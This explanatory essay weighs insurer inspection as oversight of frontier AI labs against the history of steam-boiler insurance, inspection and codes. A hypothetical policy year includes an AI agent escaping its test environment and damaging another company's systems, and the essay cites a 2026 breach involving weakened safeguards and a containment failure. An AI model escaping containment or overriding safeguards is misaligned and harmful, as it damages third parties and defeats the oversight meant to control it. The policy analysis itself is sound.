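# Could insurance-backed inspection provide credible oversight of frontier AI labs?

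## What would insurance-backed inspection of an AI lab involve?

In insurance-backed inspection, an insurer examines the business it covers because it will have to pay if that business causes a loss. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers sent their own engineers to inspect the boilers. Several legal scholars now propose something similar for frontier AI labs, the few companies (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

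*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives one of the simplest versions of the proposal. The law would require a lab to show, by buying insurance, that it can pay for harm it causes to other people. Because its own money would be at risk, the insurer would send in experts, charge more where they found danger, and monitor the lab for as long as the policy ran. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that competition would keep premiums accurate, because an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers had the funds to pay, but it would not have to judge whether a model was safe.

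Weil would make the insurance compulsory. A lab could also buy it voluntarily, and the policy would work in much the same way from day to day. The example below follows one policy through a year. The lab and its figures are invented, but the policy works like ordinary commercial insurance.

### One policy, from application to renewal

In December the lab asks an insurer for $500 million of liability cover, which pays what the lab owes to others when it harms them. The insurer starts underwriting, which means deciding whether to take the risk, at what price and on what conditions. It wants to know how much computing power the lab uses in training, what its models can do, who has access to them and how well the lab protects them from theft.

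The insurer has a commercial reason to ask how careful a lab is. If it charged every lab the same premium, careful labs would find it expensive and reckless ones would find it cheap, so the insurer would end up covering the reckless ones. Economists call this adverse selection, and it affects every line of insurance. The problem is worst when the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does, as an AI lab surely would.

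A questionnaire can only partly close that gap. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and other computer failures, replaced long annual self-assessment forms with continuous scans of customers' systems for weak points. For AI, Trout suggests red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail, and points out that red-teaming a live AI system is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so has a stake in the idea.) In Weil's version, the insurer could hire an independent evaluation firm instead of using its own staff, and the firm would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

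The inspectors visit in January, and the insurer and the lab settle the terms. The lab will pay a deductible, the first $20 million of any claim, so it still has money at stake. Above that, the insurer will pay up to the policy limits of $200 million per claim and $500 million for the year, whatever the damage.

An insurance policy's limit on a single claim can matter more than its headline figure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim whose data breach affects 100,000 customers. If the customers bring fifty lawsuits over that breach, the insurer still pays no more than $5 million in total. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too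 big*.

One insurer would rarely carry $500 million alone. Large companies usually buy a "tower" of policies stacked in layers, and Trout puts a typical layer at $5 million to $15 million. At $10 million each, the imaginary lab's tower would need fifty layers. The insurer at the bottom writes the terms and the others copy them. Any of these insurers may also buy reinsurance, in which another company takes on part of the risk in return for part of the premium. Spreading the loss makes a big policy possible, but the firm sending the inspectors may have only a small share of the total at stake, which weakens its reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

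Policies also contain exclusions, clauses that remove whole kinds of loss from the cover. Trout thinks labs' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer has no financial reason to inspect for a harm it has excluded, and some of the harms people fear most from advanced AI, such as an attack on a power grid, could well fall under these exclusions.

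Suppose the insurer estimates a 5% chance of an accident in the coming year for which the lab would owe $260 million. The lab would pay the first $20 million as its deductible, and the insurer would pay the next $200 million, which is the policy's limit. The insurer's expected payment is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million. It must also cover its staff, the inspections and the cost of keeping capital in reserve, and it wants a margin in case the 5% is wrong, so it sets the premium, the price of the policy, at $18 million.

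Nobody has decades of accident records from which to calculate that 5%. Weil argues that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, set high where there is little evidence. It could base the price on what it can observe before any accident: the computing power used to train a model, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the lab has released it. A lab whose systems were hard to assess would pay a higher premium because of the uncertainty, and could lower it by opening itself to inspection. Weil's argument depends heavily on these observable facts being a good enough guide to the danger, which is harder to establish.

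The policy also weakens the lab's incentive to prevent accidents, because the insurer would bear most of the loss. This problem is called moral hazard. For example, an extra layer of containment might cost $3 million a year and cut the annual chance of the accident from 5% to 3%. Without insurance, the lab would bear the whole $260 million loss, so the safeguard would save it an average of $5.2 million a year (2% of the loss) and be worth buying. With insurance, the lab would bear only $60 million of the loss (the $20 million deductible plus the $40 million above the limit). The safeguard would then save it an average of only $1.2 million a year, and a lab that considered only its finances would not buy it.

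The missing $4 million of savings goes to the insurer, which might therefore encourage the lab to install the safeguard. It could offer a $2.5 million discount on the premium if the lab does so. The lab would then gain $3.7 million by spending $3 million, and the insurer would still save $1.5 million. Or the insurer could make the safeguard a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the lab switched it off. Both remedies require someone to check that the safeguard exists and works. Without that check, the insurer cannot justify the discount or enforce the condition, and the lab has less reason to be careful than it had before it was insured.

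A lab that buys an annual policy in January might decide in June to train a much larger model, changing the risk the insurer had priced. Weil notes that commercial insurers routinely cover businesses that change. Workers' compensation insurers, for example, set a price based on an employer's estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year using the actual payroll. Weil would have the policy cover the lab as a whole and have the insurer reassess the risk if the lab started a new frontier training run, if it decided to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then copy and run), or if a model showed abilities beyond those the inspectors had tested. The existing terms would cover smaller updates.

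In this hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from a test environment in September and wrecks the systems of an unconnected company. The lab settles for $260 million. Before paying, the insurer investigates whether the lab kept its containment running as the policy required. The lab did, so it pays $60 million and the insurer pays $200 million, leaving $300 million of cover for the rest of the year. Weil points to a real event that was similar in some ways, a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The breach exposed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment.

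When the policy expires in December, the insurer can offer a new one at a higher price, require repairs first, or decline to renew. If the accident has convinced the insurer that the true risk was 10% a year, its expected payment doubles to $20 million, and the old premium would no longer cover even that. A refusal to renew might only embarrass the lab, but it would shut the lab down if the law required insurance to operate and no other insurer would cover it.

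### Why liability comes first

The lab in this story paid because its victim had a legal claim. Without that claim, the lab would have had no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a group preparing a report on frontier AI policy for California. The group's draft had suggested that encouraging insurance might lead markets to put more weight on public safety. Weil and Arnold replied that insurance could do so only if labs expected to be liable for the harm they caused, especially to people who were not their customers. They asked the group to add clear liability rules to that sentence, before the mention of insurance.

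Requiring labs by law to buy cover would not solve this problem. If courts cannot or will not make a lab pay for some harm, whether because of a gap in the law, a special immunity or weak enforcement, the insurer expects to pay nothing for that harm. Even if the lab had $500 million of cover, the insurer would have no reason to inspect it for that risk.

US law already exposes developers to claims, most broadly for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it, according to a 2024 essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security. A lab that carelessly builds, stores or releases a system may therefore have to pay for the injuries and property damage that follow. The victim normally has to prove the carelessness, which is hard when the lab holds the evidence.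 Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for such claims but would ease that burden. For instance, if a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime, Ramakrishnan would let the case go to a jury without further evidence of what the lab did wrong.

Another route treats the AI system as a defective product. Under strict products liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a chatbot app, a federal court in Florida accepted that the app was a product. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the ruling covered harm from defects in the app, but not from the ideas or expressions within it. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* use the same theory, arguing that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed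 to perform safely (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

The number of these cases is growing. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general filed suits of their own; *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these and several private suits. The extent of liability is still in dispute, especially when a user of the system harms someone else. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

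An insurer therefore has to predict how courts will rule as well as how the technology will behave. If its lawyers think the victim of the September accident would win only half the time, its expected payment falls from $10 million to $5 million, although the danger to the public is the same. Legislation could raise or lower that figure. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit when victims of large-scale harm could sue, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed it. The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100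 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The insurer of a lab that qualified would have little to pay for in the cases where inspection might matter most.

### Four tests of credible oversight

Even with firm liability and a well-drafted policy, the inspections might not make anyone safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that they would, based on the record of cyber insurance. Whether any inspector provides credible oversight depends on four tests: detection, motive, power and reach.

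Detection means the inspector can tell a dangerous lab from a safe one. Without it, the discounts and conditions go to the wrong labs. Liability may make detection harder. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks, since whatever they find could become evidence against them. An insurer that relied on a lab's own research would miss the risks the lab had not investigated or disclosed.

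The inspector also needs a motive to act on what it finds, because an inspector that gains by overlooking a danger will leave it in place. An insurer's motive is to avoid paying claims, but it pays only up to the policy limit. In the imaginary policy, an accident costing $260 million and one costing $260 billion would each cost the insurer $200 million. Weil concedes that for very unlikely, extreme catastrophes, an insurer would have no more at stake than an auditor working for a fee.

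An inspector needs power, meaning the ability to compel change, because otherwise a lab could read the report and carry on as before. An insurer's power comes mostly from what happens to a customer that loses its cover. Oil tankers, for example, need liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil ports. When ships carrying Iranian oil could not get it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they could not unload, their owners would not take on new cargoes, and Iran's exports plummeted. An insurer would have much less power over a lab that could keep training models without insurance.

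Finally, oversight has to cover every lab and every harm that matters, since a single lab outside it could cause the disaster that the others were made to prevent. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) lists several situations where liability, and with it an insurer's interest, would be absent or weak. AI-enabled election interference is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. A court would not hold a lab responsible for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up and so led everyone to hurry. A foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injuries occur might ignore the judgment, and strict rules in one country could drive development to another. If governments took over the labs, they would have little to fear from liability because the law often shields them from suits.

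## How did boiler insurers learn to inspect and price the risk?

An insurer covering a frontier AI lab today would have almost no accident records on which to base a price. The first boiler insurers, which opened in 1859, were not much better off. British industry had by then used steam power for more than half a century, and boilers had been bursting for much of that time, but few people had studied why. The insurers learned by sending engineers to inspect boilers year after year and recording what they found.

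### Why boilers burst

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel with a fire under or inside it. Because the steam cannot escape freely, the pressure rises and the water gets much hotter than it could in an open pot. If a plate tears, the pressure drops and some of that water turns to steam at once, which forces the tear wider. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) compares this to gunpowder, which burns slowly enough to keep pushing a bullet until it leaves the gun. In a boiler working at 60 pounds per square inch, each cubic foot of water had about the explosive effect of a pound of gunpowder. Marten was the chief engineer of a boiler insurer in the English Midlands, and the book includes two papers he gave to fellow engineers in 1866 and 1870.

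Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick and other engineers began to use pressures above 30 pounds, which were more economical, and by the 1840s Britain had thousands of high-pressure boilers. Their design had not improved enough to bear the strain, and many of the people in charge of them had no training. A safety valve lets steam out when the pressure gets too high, but some attendants held the valve down with bricks to get more pressure. Robert Baker, a factory inspector, doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. He knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above them.

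Recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 486 in the 1850s. Bartrip accepts that better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase.

A boiler could also burst at its ordinary pressure because the metal had worn too thin. Marten thought corrosion was the greatest danger, because nobody could restore a plate's thickness once it had rusted, and much of the rust was out of sight. Owners covered boilers with brickwork, sand or ashes to keep the heat in, and leaking water then corroded the metal underneath. In one case, ashes and damp dangerously thinned the tops of a set of boilers in less than two years.

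People could misjudge even corrosion they could see. At Aberaman in Wales, two boilers exploded together in 1864, about eight years after water from some iron mines began corroding them. People had watched the corrosion for years and had not thought it deep enough to matter.

### What inquests missed

Britain had no good way of learning from these accidents. Until the 1880s the only way to investigate an explosion was a coroner's inquest, and a coroner could hold one only if somebody had died. Jurors rarely understood engineering, and most witnesses understood it even less. Sir William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who often gave evidence, complained that juries almost always ruled the deaths accidental, and that owners took this as permission to carry on as before. A coroner could call an expert, but it was unclear who would pay. After a fatal explosion at Sutton Courtenay in 1869, the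 jurors recommended a scientific investigation, but the coroner explained that he had no authority to pay for one.

Another obstacle, according to Marten, was that people kept quiet for fear of incriminating someone, since an inquest could end in a verdict of manslaughter. (Ramakrishnan has a similar worry about AI developers.) Newspapers described the wreckage at length but usually left out the boiler's construction, dimensions and working pressure.

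People explained boiler explosions with some odd theories. In 1866 a Leicester jury accepted that steam had split into its component gases and formed an explosive mixture inside the boiler. Marten thought the manhole, the opening through which people got in to clean, had weakened the shell. A more popular theory was that the attendant had let the water run low and then pumped cold water onto red-hot plates. Experimenters had tried this more than once without causing an explosion. The theory did harm because it distracted owners from faults they could have fixed. Long internal tubes, for example, often collapsed because they lacked strengthening rings. In more than one row of boilers, this happened to one boiler after another while people still believed the rings were unnecessary.

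### Inspection without insurance

Fairbairn suggested regular boiler inspection at an inquest in 1851, when he still thought that local or national government might run it. In 1853 he traced an explosion that had killed seven people at a Blackburn mill to the boiler's defective condition, according to the history site Electric Scotland. By then he had decided against a government scheme and begun to think of a private one that manufacturers would pay for.

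On 23 January 1855, with 271 steam users enrolled, Fairbairn and his supporters formally set up what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Fairbairn openly said that one of its purposes was to remove any excuse for government inspection. According to Bartrip, firms within 35 miles of Manchester could join for £2 and paid thirty shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. Its inspectors examined the boilers regularly, sent the owner a report after each visit and kept a copy. The members included cotton manufacturers, metal founders, sawmills and builders, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*.

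The scheme was a modest success at best. Its 635 invitations brought in 271 founding members, and Fairbairn later admitted that only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users had enrolled. Its inspectors could find a dangerous boiler but could not force the owner to repair it. Under the association's rules, inspectors only gave advice, and the owner kept full responsibility. The association also lost no money if a boiler it had inspected blew up.

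### Insurers enter the market

Some owners stayed out of the association because it did not offer insurance. In 1859 a new Manchester firm, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, began to sell insurance and inspection together. Robert Longridge, who had run the association's inspections from the start, became the company's chief engineer that year, according to Grace's Guide's *Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Co*. The antiquarian bookseller Elton Engineering Books describes a set of his reports for the company from 1859 to 1879, in which he constantly recommended improvements and modifications.

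The association's committee thought that boiler insurance "would tend to increase rather than diminish accidents", because it would encourage carelessness that deserved to be punished. This moral-hazard objection was fair, but owners liked the new product and the association lost business. In 1864 it gave in and offered a guarantee that made it financially liable if a boiler it had inspected exploded. Bartrip calls this insurance in all but name. In 1932 the association became part of an insurance company.

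Insurance gave the inspector a reason to care about the result, but sometimes only a weak one. Steam users frequently insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, as a cheap way to get an inspection. With so little at risk, the insurer sometimes did not think an inspection was worthwhile. The *Bradford Observer*, a local newspaper, suggested in 1879 that an insurer that had neglected its inspection should have to pay for the real damage when the boiler burst.

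The early British policies also did little for victims. For much of the century, insurance against harm to the public was considered contrary to public policy, so boiler insurance mainly covered the owner's property. Workers still gained from the inspections, because the explosions that wrecked mills also killed the people inside. The risk to his own property gave an owner good reason to insure a boiler even if no court would ever make him pay a victim. An AI lab, however, might cause a disaster elsewhere and suffer little physical damage itself, so the modern proposals rely heavily on liability.

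### The Hartford company

In the 1850s, boilers in the United States exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB). Most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God, and factory owners assumed that they would lose a boiler and one or two workers. In 1857, several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club, where they often talked about the explosions. They came to think that inspection would make boilers safer, and that insurance would both give people an incentive to inspect and guarantee the quality of the inspection. In 1865, a boiler disaster on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. Members of the club were among those who founded HSB the next year, on 30 June 1866.

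That account comes from the company itself and may flatter the founders, but the company's early practice fits it. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the figures for February 1869, when Hartford had about 2,500 boilers in its care. Its inspectors examined 332 boilers that month and found 226 defects, 26 of which they classed as dangerous. They found 22 overloaded safety valves and condemned four boilers as beyond repair, which the owners were replacing.

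Hartford did not insure a boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. This gave its inspectors some of the power that Fairbairn's had lacked, although an owner could still run a bad boiler without insurance. The company also had a direct interest in the boilers it insured. When one of them was slightly damaged in Providence that month, an inspector went there at once, and the company paid for the repair.

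Frank Fitch recalled in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916) that for seventeen years Hartford was the only company in the country selling this kind of insurance. A rival specialist opened in 1883 but soon went out of business. By 1916 thirteen companies were in the field, most of which also sold other kinds of insurance. As Hartford's auditor, Fitch knew its accounts well, but he also had a reason to present its methods favourably.

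### Learning what to look for

Some states and cities already required annual boiler inspections when Hartford started. Their inspectors used only the hydraulic test, filling the boiler with water and raising the pressure above its normal working level to see whether it held. Hartford complained in its 1869 report that this test missed internal corrosion and scale, the crust that minerals in the water leave on the plates. One of its inspectors had tapped a badly corroded plate with a hammer and gone through it. The company had found many similar cases in places where the inspection laws were in full force.

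Marten agreed. He thought the test was useful for checking the workmanship of a new boiler, or for a boiler too cramped to enter, but he knew of old boilers that had withstood twice their working pressure despite being dangerously corroded. The only reliable method was to examine every part, inside and out, at frequent intervals. This meant emptying the boiler and climbing in, and crawling through the brick flues that carried hot gases around the outside. Many flues were too narrow for a person to enter, so an inspector could not see the metal without pulling down the brickwork. Marten urged owners to build wider flues, with loose bricks that an inspector could take out to look at the seams. He admitted that wide flues wasted a little heat, but thought the access was well worth it.

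Insurers' own inspectors did not always make a full examination. Hartford's February 1869 figures show 261 external examinations and only 84 internal ones.

The other source of knowledge was explosions that had already happened. By 1866 Marten had collected records of 1,046 of them, in Britain and abroad, and for 397 he could not say what the cause had been. In 1870 he reported on 219 more that had occurred in Britain over the previous four years, and put only eight down to uncertain or outside causes. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because the first list included many old and foreign cases that were hard to trace. Still, the newer list gave a fairly clear picture:

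- 89 explosions came from worn-out, corroded or burnt plates.
- 69 came from bad construction, defective fittings or a lack of repair.
- 28 came from low water, scale or mud, or flues that were set too high.
- 25 came from excessive pressure, including overloaded safety valves.

Low water, which many people blamed, could account for at most 28 of the 219 explosions. Marten also counted 62 from faults that only periodic examination could have found, and believed it would have caught the causes of nearly all the others too. He worked for a company that sold such examinations, but other engineers could check his published cases, which included drawings of the torn plates. By 1870 manufacturers had stopped making several of the weakest designs, such as the balloon boiler, whose bottom flexed with every change of pressure until the joint failed.

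Hartford did the same kind of work on a much larger scale. It employed salaried inspectors who filed reports on every boiler they visited, and it published the totals in its journal, *The Locomotive*. Fitch reprinted the figures for 1915, when the inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. A selection shows how much the danger varied with the type of defect:

| Defect found in 1915 | Cases | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
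|---|---|---|---|
| Scale stuck to the plates | 42,673 | 1,557 | 4% |
| Internal corrosion | 17,843 | 867 | 5% |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 | 44% |
| Faulty pressure gauges | 7,958 | 1,050 | 13% |
| Faulty blow-offs (drains for mud and water) | 5,185 | 1,616 | 31% |
| Overloaded safety valves | 1,489 | 453 | 30% |
| No pressure gauge at all | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| All defects, including types not listed | 178,992 | 22,077 | 12% |

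Scale was by far the most common problem, but it usually posed no immediate danger. Defective tubes made up about 8% of all defects but 30% of the dangerous ones. New inspectors could learn from such figures where to look most carefully, which the engineers of the 1850s had to work out for themselves. Over the ten years to 1915, the company recorded nearly 1.7 million defects.

Fitch thought that finding and repairing these defects had probably prevented some disastrous explosions. That seems likely, but we can't tell from the table how many, because Hartford's own inspectors decided what counted as dangerous and nobody knows how many of those boilers would have burst if left alone. Fitch also wrote that inspection lowered the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, but he gave no figures.

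### Setting a price

Hartford's founders had little evidence to guide their first prices. Fitch believed that they looked at the limited experience of the English companies but relied mostly on their own judgment of what inspections and losses would cost. They charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. The rate rose with the boiler's permitted operating pressure.

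Fitch gave the example of a plant with two boilers. The owner insured each boiler for $750 and the machinery and buildings for $2,500, for a total of $4,000. At a pressure of 80 pounds per square inch, the rate was 1%, or $40 a year. At higher pressures, the rate rose in steps to 1.5%, or $60 a year.

By the early 1880s, boiler pressure no longer had much effect on the price of insurance, even though it was easy to measure and plainly connected to the danger. Insurers had learned from experience to notice other differences between customers. Sawmill boilers exploded considerably more often than those of street railways and power companies, at least partly because sawmills looked after them badly. But street railways and power companies cost insurers more than the average customer, and Fitch thought the frequent, large swings in demand on street railway boilers were an important reason. An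 insurer would have missed this if it had counted only explosions. But insurers that considered only money had less reason to worry about a poor sawmill with cheap buildings, however many people worked there.

The percentage method lasted until 1913, long after underwriters had recognised its faults. It worked tolerably well while each boiler had its own small sum insured. It made less sense once insurers began to sell blanket policies, in which a single sum covered the owner's whole plant, other people's property and eventually deaths and injuries. The problem grew worse when owners started to replace several small boilers with one big one, because insurers still set the amount of cover per boiler. If an insurer allowed $6,000 of cover per boiler and charged 1%, an owner with three boilers would pay $180 a year. If he replaced them with one large boiler of the same total power, he would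 pay $60, although Fitch thought the hazard had probably increased.

The method also made it hard to see what the customer was paying for. Inspection took about half of Hartford's premium income, and its cost did not depend on the sum insured. An inspector needed as long to examine a boiler with $1,000 of cover as one with $10,000. He spent more time per boiler in the South and West, where he had to travel between small, scattered plants, than in the crowded industrial towns of the North. Fitch warned against cutting inspection to save money, because claims could rise by much more than the amount saved.

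He therefore recommended a formula that priced inspection separately from expected losses:

*premium = (25 × N + L) + (2 × M + 0.10 × M × N)*

N is the number of boilers, M is the amount of cover in thousands of dollars, and L is an adjustment for how expensive it is to send inspectors to that district. The first bracket pays for inspection, commission and administration, at $25 a boiler plus the local adjustment. The second pays for losses. It charges $2 for every thousand dollars of cover, plus another 10 cents per thousand for each boiler, since every extra boiler adds a little to the chance of an explosion. (Digitised text of the paper has 35 in place of 25 in one sentence, but 25 each time the formula appears.)

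Suppose a factory has three boilers and $30,000 of cover, in a district where the adjustment is $6. The boilers and the adjustment are hypothetical, but the other constants are Fitch's.

- **Inspection and expenses:** 3 × $25, plus $6, comes to $81.
- **Losses:** 30 × $2 is $60, and 30 × 3 × $0.10 is $9, which makes $69.
- **Premium:** $81 + $69 = $150.

If the owner replaces the three boilers with a single large one and keeps the same cover, the inspection part of the premium falls from $81 to $31, because the inspector has less to examine. The loss part falls only from $69 to $63. The total premium therefore falls from $150 to $94, whereas under the old method it would have dropped by two thirds.

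For the two-boiler plant with $4,000 of cover, the formula would charge $8.80 for losses and at least $50 for inspection and expenses. An early boiler policy of that size was therefore mostly a contract for inspection with a little insurance attached, much like the £100 policies that British steam users had bought.

The formula was partly guesswork. Fitch called the allowance for expenses "somewhat arbitrary", and he did not explain where the figures of $2 and 10 cents came from. Fifty years after Hartford's founding, he still described scientific accuracy as a goal that better data would bring closer. Decades later, the actuary Seymour Smith remarked that most people considered boiler insurance a matter for engineers alone.

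Hartford's history gives some support to Weil's argument that an insurer can start without decades of accident records, since Hartford did so and survived. But its first policies covered only a few thousand dollars each, so a wrong guess cost little, and it could correct its prices as it examined thousands of similar machines. An insurer that began with $500 million of cover for each of a handful of AI labs would have much less room for error.

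Insurance also left out some of the most dangerous boilers, because railways mostly did not insure their locomotives. Locomotives exploded often, sometimes on the main lines, and could do hundreds of thousands of dollars of damage. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways, eventually required companies to get its approval for how they designed, built and inspected locomotive boilers. According to Fitch, explosions decreased noticeably over the next year or two.

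### Losses nobody could forecast

Boiler insurers had more trouble with catastrophes. In 1894, thirty-six boilers exploded at the same time at Shamokin, Pennsylvania. Seven exploded together at a St Louis traction company in 1903, and three at Milwaukee in 1909, with a loss of about $125,000. The 1905 explosion at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and did about $250,000 of damage. Fitch counted it among the worst in the history of the business.

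Insurers long kept their own exposure low. Until a few years before 1916, they considered about $5,000 a boiler the proper average cover. Fitch pointed out that this limit was far below the cost of a catastrophe, so the owner had to bear the rest. Policies grew as insurers became richer and new laws made employers pay for more injuries. By 1916, policies for several hundred thousand dollars were no longer unusual, and insurers were increasingly passing part of the largest risks to reinsurers. One bad accident under a policy that large could push an insurer's losses above any it had had before.

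The 10-cent charge in the formula was partly meant to pay for these events, but Fitch did not claim to have calculated their cost, because too much depended on chance. An exploding boiler could travel half a mile or more, and the damage depended on which way it flew and who was in its path. He thought one might as well try to predict the next earthquake and its damage from the record of earlier ones. In his view, the wisest course was to guard against such explosions with "the best possible inspection service".

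That was sensible advice for boilers, because a catastrophe usually started the same way as a minor accident. A corroded plate might give way at an isolated colliery, hurting nobody, or beneath a crowded factory. The inspector looked for the same corrosion in both places and had seen thousands of examples. The damage from even the worst explosion was also local. Thirty-six boilers could explode together at Shamokin without damaging any in the next town, so the insurer still had its other customers' premiums to help pay the claim.

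## How did private boiler rules become engineering codes and law?

In 1888 Hartford used what it had learned from examining boilers to write specifications for building them, called the Hartford Standards. A year later the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted these as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a history of the boiler inspectors' national organisation.

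HSB now claims that its standards "quickly became the specifications for boiler design, manufacture and maintenance". Persuading a whole trade association was an achievement, but the specifications had no legal force, so boiler makers could still ignore them and sell owners cheaper boilers that didn't meet them.

### The Brockton explosion

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. About 400 people were at work, half of them in the part of the building that collapsed. Fire broke out within minutes, and the sprinklers were useless because the collapse had broken their pipes. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117.

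According to Hartford's report, the factory's boiler had been insured and inspected since 1891, when it was new. *The Locomotive* published the report the month after the explosion, and *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), a thread on a railway preservation forum, reprints it. A Hartford inspector last examined the inside of the boiler on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it perfectly safe. As far as anyone could establish, the factory did not use it again until 19 March, the day before it exploded.

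Low water, the most popular explanation for boiler explosions, had not caused this one either. Massachusetts law already required a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and lets steam escape if the water drops too far, and this boiler's plug survived the explosion unmelted.

The fault was in a lap joint, a seam the maker had formed by rolling steel plates into cylinders, overlapping the edges and riveting them together. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the plate bends slightly at the joint whenever the pressure changes, and after some years it may crack. Hartford's inspectors found thousands of cracks in boilers every year, according to the New England Historical Society, but they could not see between the two plates of a lap joint. A crack there starts on the hidden surface and works outwards, and it neither shows nor leaks until it breaks through.

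Hartford thought that its inspector probably could not have found the crack, and it was not certain that the crack had existed in December. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but at the inquest two state inspectors agreed with three insurance inspectors that no known test would reveal such a crack. An insurer's representative quoted in American Machinist described an earlier explosion at Rochester, where the insurer's inspector had been in the boiler room for less than five minutes, chatting with the attendant, when a joint gave way. The representative thought that only cutting up the boiler would have exposed the fault.

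The district attorney, Asa French, found no evidence that anyone was criminally responsible. He put the moral responsibility on whoever had devised this type of boiler.

Better inspection would therefore probably not have saved the factory, but a butt joint might have. In a butt joint, the edges of the plate meet without overlapping and the maker rivets strips of steel over them, so the shell stays round. Hartford's report described lap-joint cracks as "well-known sources of danger", yet this boiler had been insurable for thirteen years. An insurer that refused all lap-joint boilers would have lost many customers, probably to a competitor, whereas a law could bind every boiler maker at once.

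Some steam enthusiasts still think the lap joint got more blame than it deserved. Jim Templin argues in the forum thread that the real cause was the cheap practice of punching rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them and made it liable to crack. An inspector could not tell from a finished boiler how the maker had formed the holes, but he could easily see what kind of joint it had. Templin suspects this is why inspectors pushed for butt joints. If he is right, the rule was still useful, because it replaced something inspectors couldn't check with something they could. Rules for AI labs might similarly have to govern how a lab trains a model, if no test of the finished model would reveal the danger.

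### From Massachusetts to a national code

Just before seven in the morning on 6 December 1906, another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts. Austin (2012), in *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906*, estimates that it would have killed hundreds of people if the factory had been in production. The governor demanded action on public safety in his inaugural address the next month. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts a new state boiler law, which it dates to 1909, among the results.

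A five-member Board of Boiler Rules drafted the technical requirements. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, its brief first document limited boiler pressures, with a maximum of 25 pounds per square inch for cast iron, and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets. The board still exists, and under the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*, a state official chairs it. The other four seats go to an operating engineer and to representatives of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers.

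Ohio began drafting its own boiler laws in 1911. That year Edward Meier, who was president of both ASME and the Heine Boiler Company, proposed a national code. He may have done so because a company that sold boilers across the country could now expect different rules in each state. ASME appointed a committee in September.

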